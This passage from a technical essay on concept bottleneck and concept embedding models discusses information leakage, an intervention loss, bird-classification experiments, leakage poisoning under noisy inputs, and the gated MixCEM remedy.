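To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the joint loss, with its own weight $\lambda_{int}$. It is the task loss after setting every concept to its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{int} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

This requires only one more pass through the label predictor, and added about 10% to a CEM's training time. As $\lambda_{int}$ grows without limit, the term amounts to independent training in a model whose bottleneck has no remainder. The paper treats RandInt as an approximation to the term, but the approximation is loose. With 22 concepts and $p_{int}$ = 0.25, RandInt replaces 5.5 scores on average, and the chance that it replaces all 22 is about 6 in 100 trillion.

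A short proof connects the loss with sufficiency. Assume that after full correction the label predictor receives exactly the true concepts $C$ and the remainder $R$. With cross-entropy and a flexible enough predictor, the lowest possible loss is

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so lowering the loss means raising $I(Y; R \mid C)$, as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes the split into concepts and remainder, so it doesn't show that training will produce localization. In the coin example, the loss is zero whether the remainder is the second coin or the answer.

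Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training tends towards the better solution because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first. If the label predictor reads each concept from the place where the correction enters, the encoder only has to supply the information that the concepts lack. Copying the concepts into the remainder as well would give the encoder more to learn. The true values used in this pass also contain no errors, which probably further pushes training towards a label predictor that uses them.

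#### Experiments with 22 bird concepts

The main experiments use a reduced CUB with 7 of the 28 attribute groups, or 22 concepts. Without the new loss, several leaky models hardly improved under corrections, or got worse. These included joint models with logits, CEMs without RandInt, and hybrid models with 500 unnamed units. Corrections worked well for hybrids with a small channel and CEMs with RandInt. With all 112 concepts, corrections improved every model, though the CEM without RandInt gained very little. The problem therefore comes mainly from leakage combined with missing concepts.

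Adding the new loss made all the unresponsive models respond. The paper examines the large hybrid most closely:

| | Hybrid with the loss | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The hybrid is almost 26 points more accurate and detects the concepts about equally well. To check whether it uses them the same way, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five largest label-predictor weights for each species and compared the lists between models. The hybrid and the independent model shared 4.31 of the five on average, which can't be chance, since any of the hybrid's 522 units could have made the list. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the new loss shared 2.01 with the independent model.

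In another test, Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no concept loss, and picked 22 of its internal units to be set to the true concept values during the new loss's extra pass. After training, the network responded to corrections, and even without corrections, the chosen units predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.79%. This supports the hypothesis about localization, because it shows that the way a label predictor uses corrected values can push the encoder towards representing the concepts. The network still learned from concept labels, since they supplied the corrected values. Its AUC is also far below what a concept loss achieves, so the new term can't replace one.

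The pattern held on four more datasets, with some limits. On animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, joint soft models trained with the new loss beat the independent model before any corrections, but corrections then reduced their accuracy because each one overwrote information the model was using. On SUN, a scene dataset with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga also trained versions that randomly dropped 75% of the unnamed units, to keep the channel from memorising the training images.

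### What corrections and weights leave open

These results show that leakage doesn't always ruin interventions. They don't settle whether a user can tell why the model gave a particular answer, which is Parisini and colleagues' main concern.

An intervention curve rises when the label predictor responds correctly to corrections of concepts that the encoder got wrong. Where the encoder was already right, a correction changes little or nothing, so the curve gives no evidence of what determined the label. Espinosa Zarlenga also chose $\lambda_{int}$ for the best average accuracy over the validation curve, so the models were selected for responding well to interventions.

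The overlap of weights is better evidence because it concerns the label predictor itself. It shows that the most heavily weighted units for a species are nearly the same concepts that an independent model relies on. But comparing only the largest weights would miss the combined effect of many small ones. Five concept weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a species' score, while 500 unnamed units, each with a weight of 0.05 and an output of 1, add 25.

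Debot and Marra distinguish functional interpretability from representation interpretability. The hybrid has functional interpretability because its label predictor is a plain sum, but it lacks representation interpretability because 500 of the sum's 522 inputs have no meaning. In a CEM, the same vectors hold both named and unnamed information, so a reader can't even see which is which.

The accuracies give a rough idea of how much the hybrid depends on its channel. Suppose that, with the channel fixed, its 22 concepts supported the same 47.61% as the independent model. The channel would then have to change at least 25.7% of the answers, so the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) could be at most about 74%, and it could be far lower. In the earlier knee example, a model that ignored bone spurs and read the severity directly from its channel would have a full-correction loss as low as one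 that used both. Measuring SIS alongside the intervention curve would show which kind of model the training had produced. For a CEM, a developer could measure SIS by replacing each concept's two vectors with that concept's average $v^+$ and $v^-$ over the training images, and counting how many answers stay the same.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its answers when concepts are missing, so a leaky model loses nothing by explaining them partially. This seems to confuse explaining why the right answer is right with explaining why the model gave its answer. When concepts are missing, the named ones can't do the first, but they can still fully do the second if the label predictor receives only binary concept values. A doctor using such a model can work out from the listed signs why it graded a knee as severe, and can see that it had no basis for telling two similar knees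 apart. The hybrid gives the doctor a much better grade but only part of the reason for it. Choosing between them depends on whether the doctor needs to check the reasoning or mainly wants to improve the result, so accuracy figures alone aren't enough to make the choice.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Information that remains after a correction can also do harm. In 2025, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested how interventions work when the inputs differ from the training data, for example because the image is noisy. They note that an expert's help would be most valuable on such inputs, since a person can often still read a noisy x-ray.

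In ordinary bottleneck models, accuracy started lower on noisy images than on clean ones but reached the same level once every concept was corrected, because the label predictor then received the same zeros and ones in both cases. A CEM remained significantly worse on noisy images even after every correction. Its mixed vectors for clean and noisy images formed separate groups both before and after the interventions. The paper calls this weakness leakage poisoning. Models with side channels also have it, because correcting the concepts leaves the channel's values unchanged.

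The coin model shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose a smudge on the lens makes the second entry of both vectors −2 in every photograph. The first two entries then add up to at most −1, so the model always answers "no" and is right 25% of the time. Correcting the first coin doesn't change the answer, although a model that used only the true concept would be right 75% of the time.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues turn this comparison into a requirement called bounded intervenability. After users correct any set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate on any test data as the best possible classifier that knows only the values of those concepts. This requirement is in tension with accuracy when concepts are missing, because that accuracy depends on information that remains after corrections.

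This result also weakens one part of the later position paper, which acknowledges the danger under distribution shift but sets aside safety concerns such as shortcut learning as general problems of neural networks. Shortcut learning is a general problem, but the ordinary bottleneck models in the same comparison didn't show the failure of corrections on noisy images, so that failure isn't general to neural networks.

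#### A gate on the unnamed information

The 2025 paper's remedy is the mixture of concept embeddings model, or MixCEM. It gives each concept two global vectors, $\bar{v}_i^+$ and $\bar{v}_i^-$, which training learns once and which are the same for every image. It then adds a residual $r_i(x)$ that depends on the image:

$$v_i^{\pm} = \bar{v}_i^{\pm} + (1 - H(p_i))\; r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

$H(p_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted score, so the factor in front of the residual works as a gate. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had observed that concept scores are much less certain on noisy images, and the gate uses this as a warning sign:

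| Score | Entropy | Share of the residual that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 53% |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

As in a CEM, the model mixes the two vectors according to the score, and a correction replaces that score. If the gate is closed, the correction inserts a fixed global vector, much as it would insert a fixed 1 or 0 in an ordinary model. Training includes a loss similar to $\mathcal{L}_{int}$ and randomly drops the residuals, so the label predictor learns to work with the global vectors alone. After training, the developer calibrates the scores, because the gate depends on how accurately the model estimates its own uncertainty.

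Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM was significantly more accurate than strong alternatives, with and without corrections, on both familiar and shifted inputs and on both complete and incomplete concept sets.

The gate closes only if the shift makes the concept scores uncertain. In the coin example, a smudge that blurs the whole photograph would push the first coin's score towards 0.5 and close the gate, and correcting the concept would then restore the 75%. A smudge over the second coin alone would leave the first coin's score at 0.99, so the gate would let through 92% of the faulty residual, −1.84 instead of −2, and the model would still always answer "no". Neural networks are often confident on unfamiliar images too, so a developer should test the kinds of shift that are likely to occur in use, not only added noise.

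MixCEM has another advantage even without a shift. It keeps the global vectors separate from the residuals, so a developer can set every residual to zero and count how many answers change. An ordinary CEM does not separate the two, so its users would have to construct average vectors to get a comparable figure.
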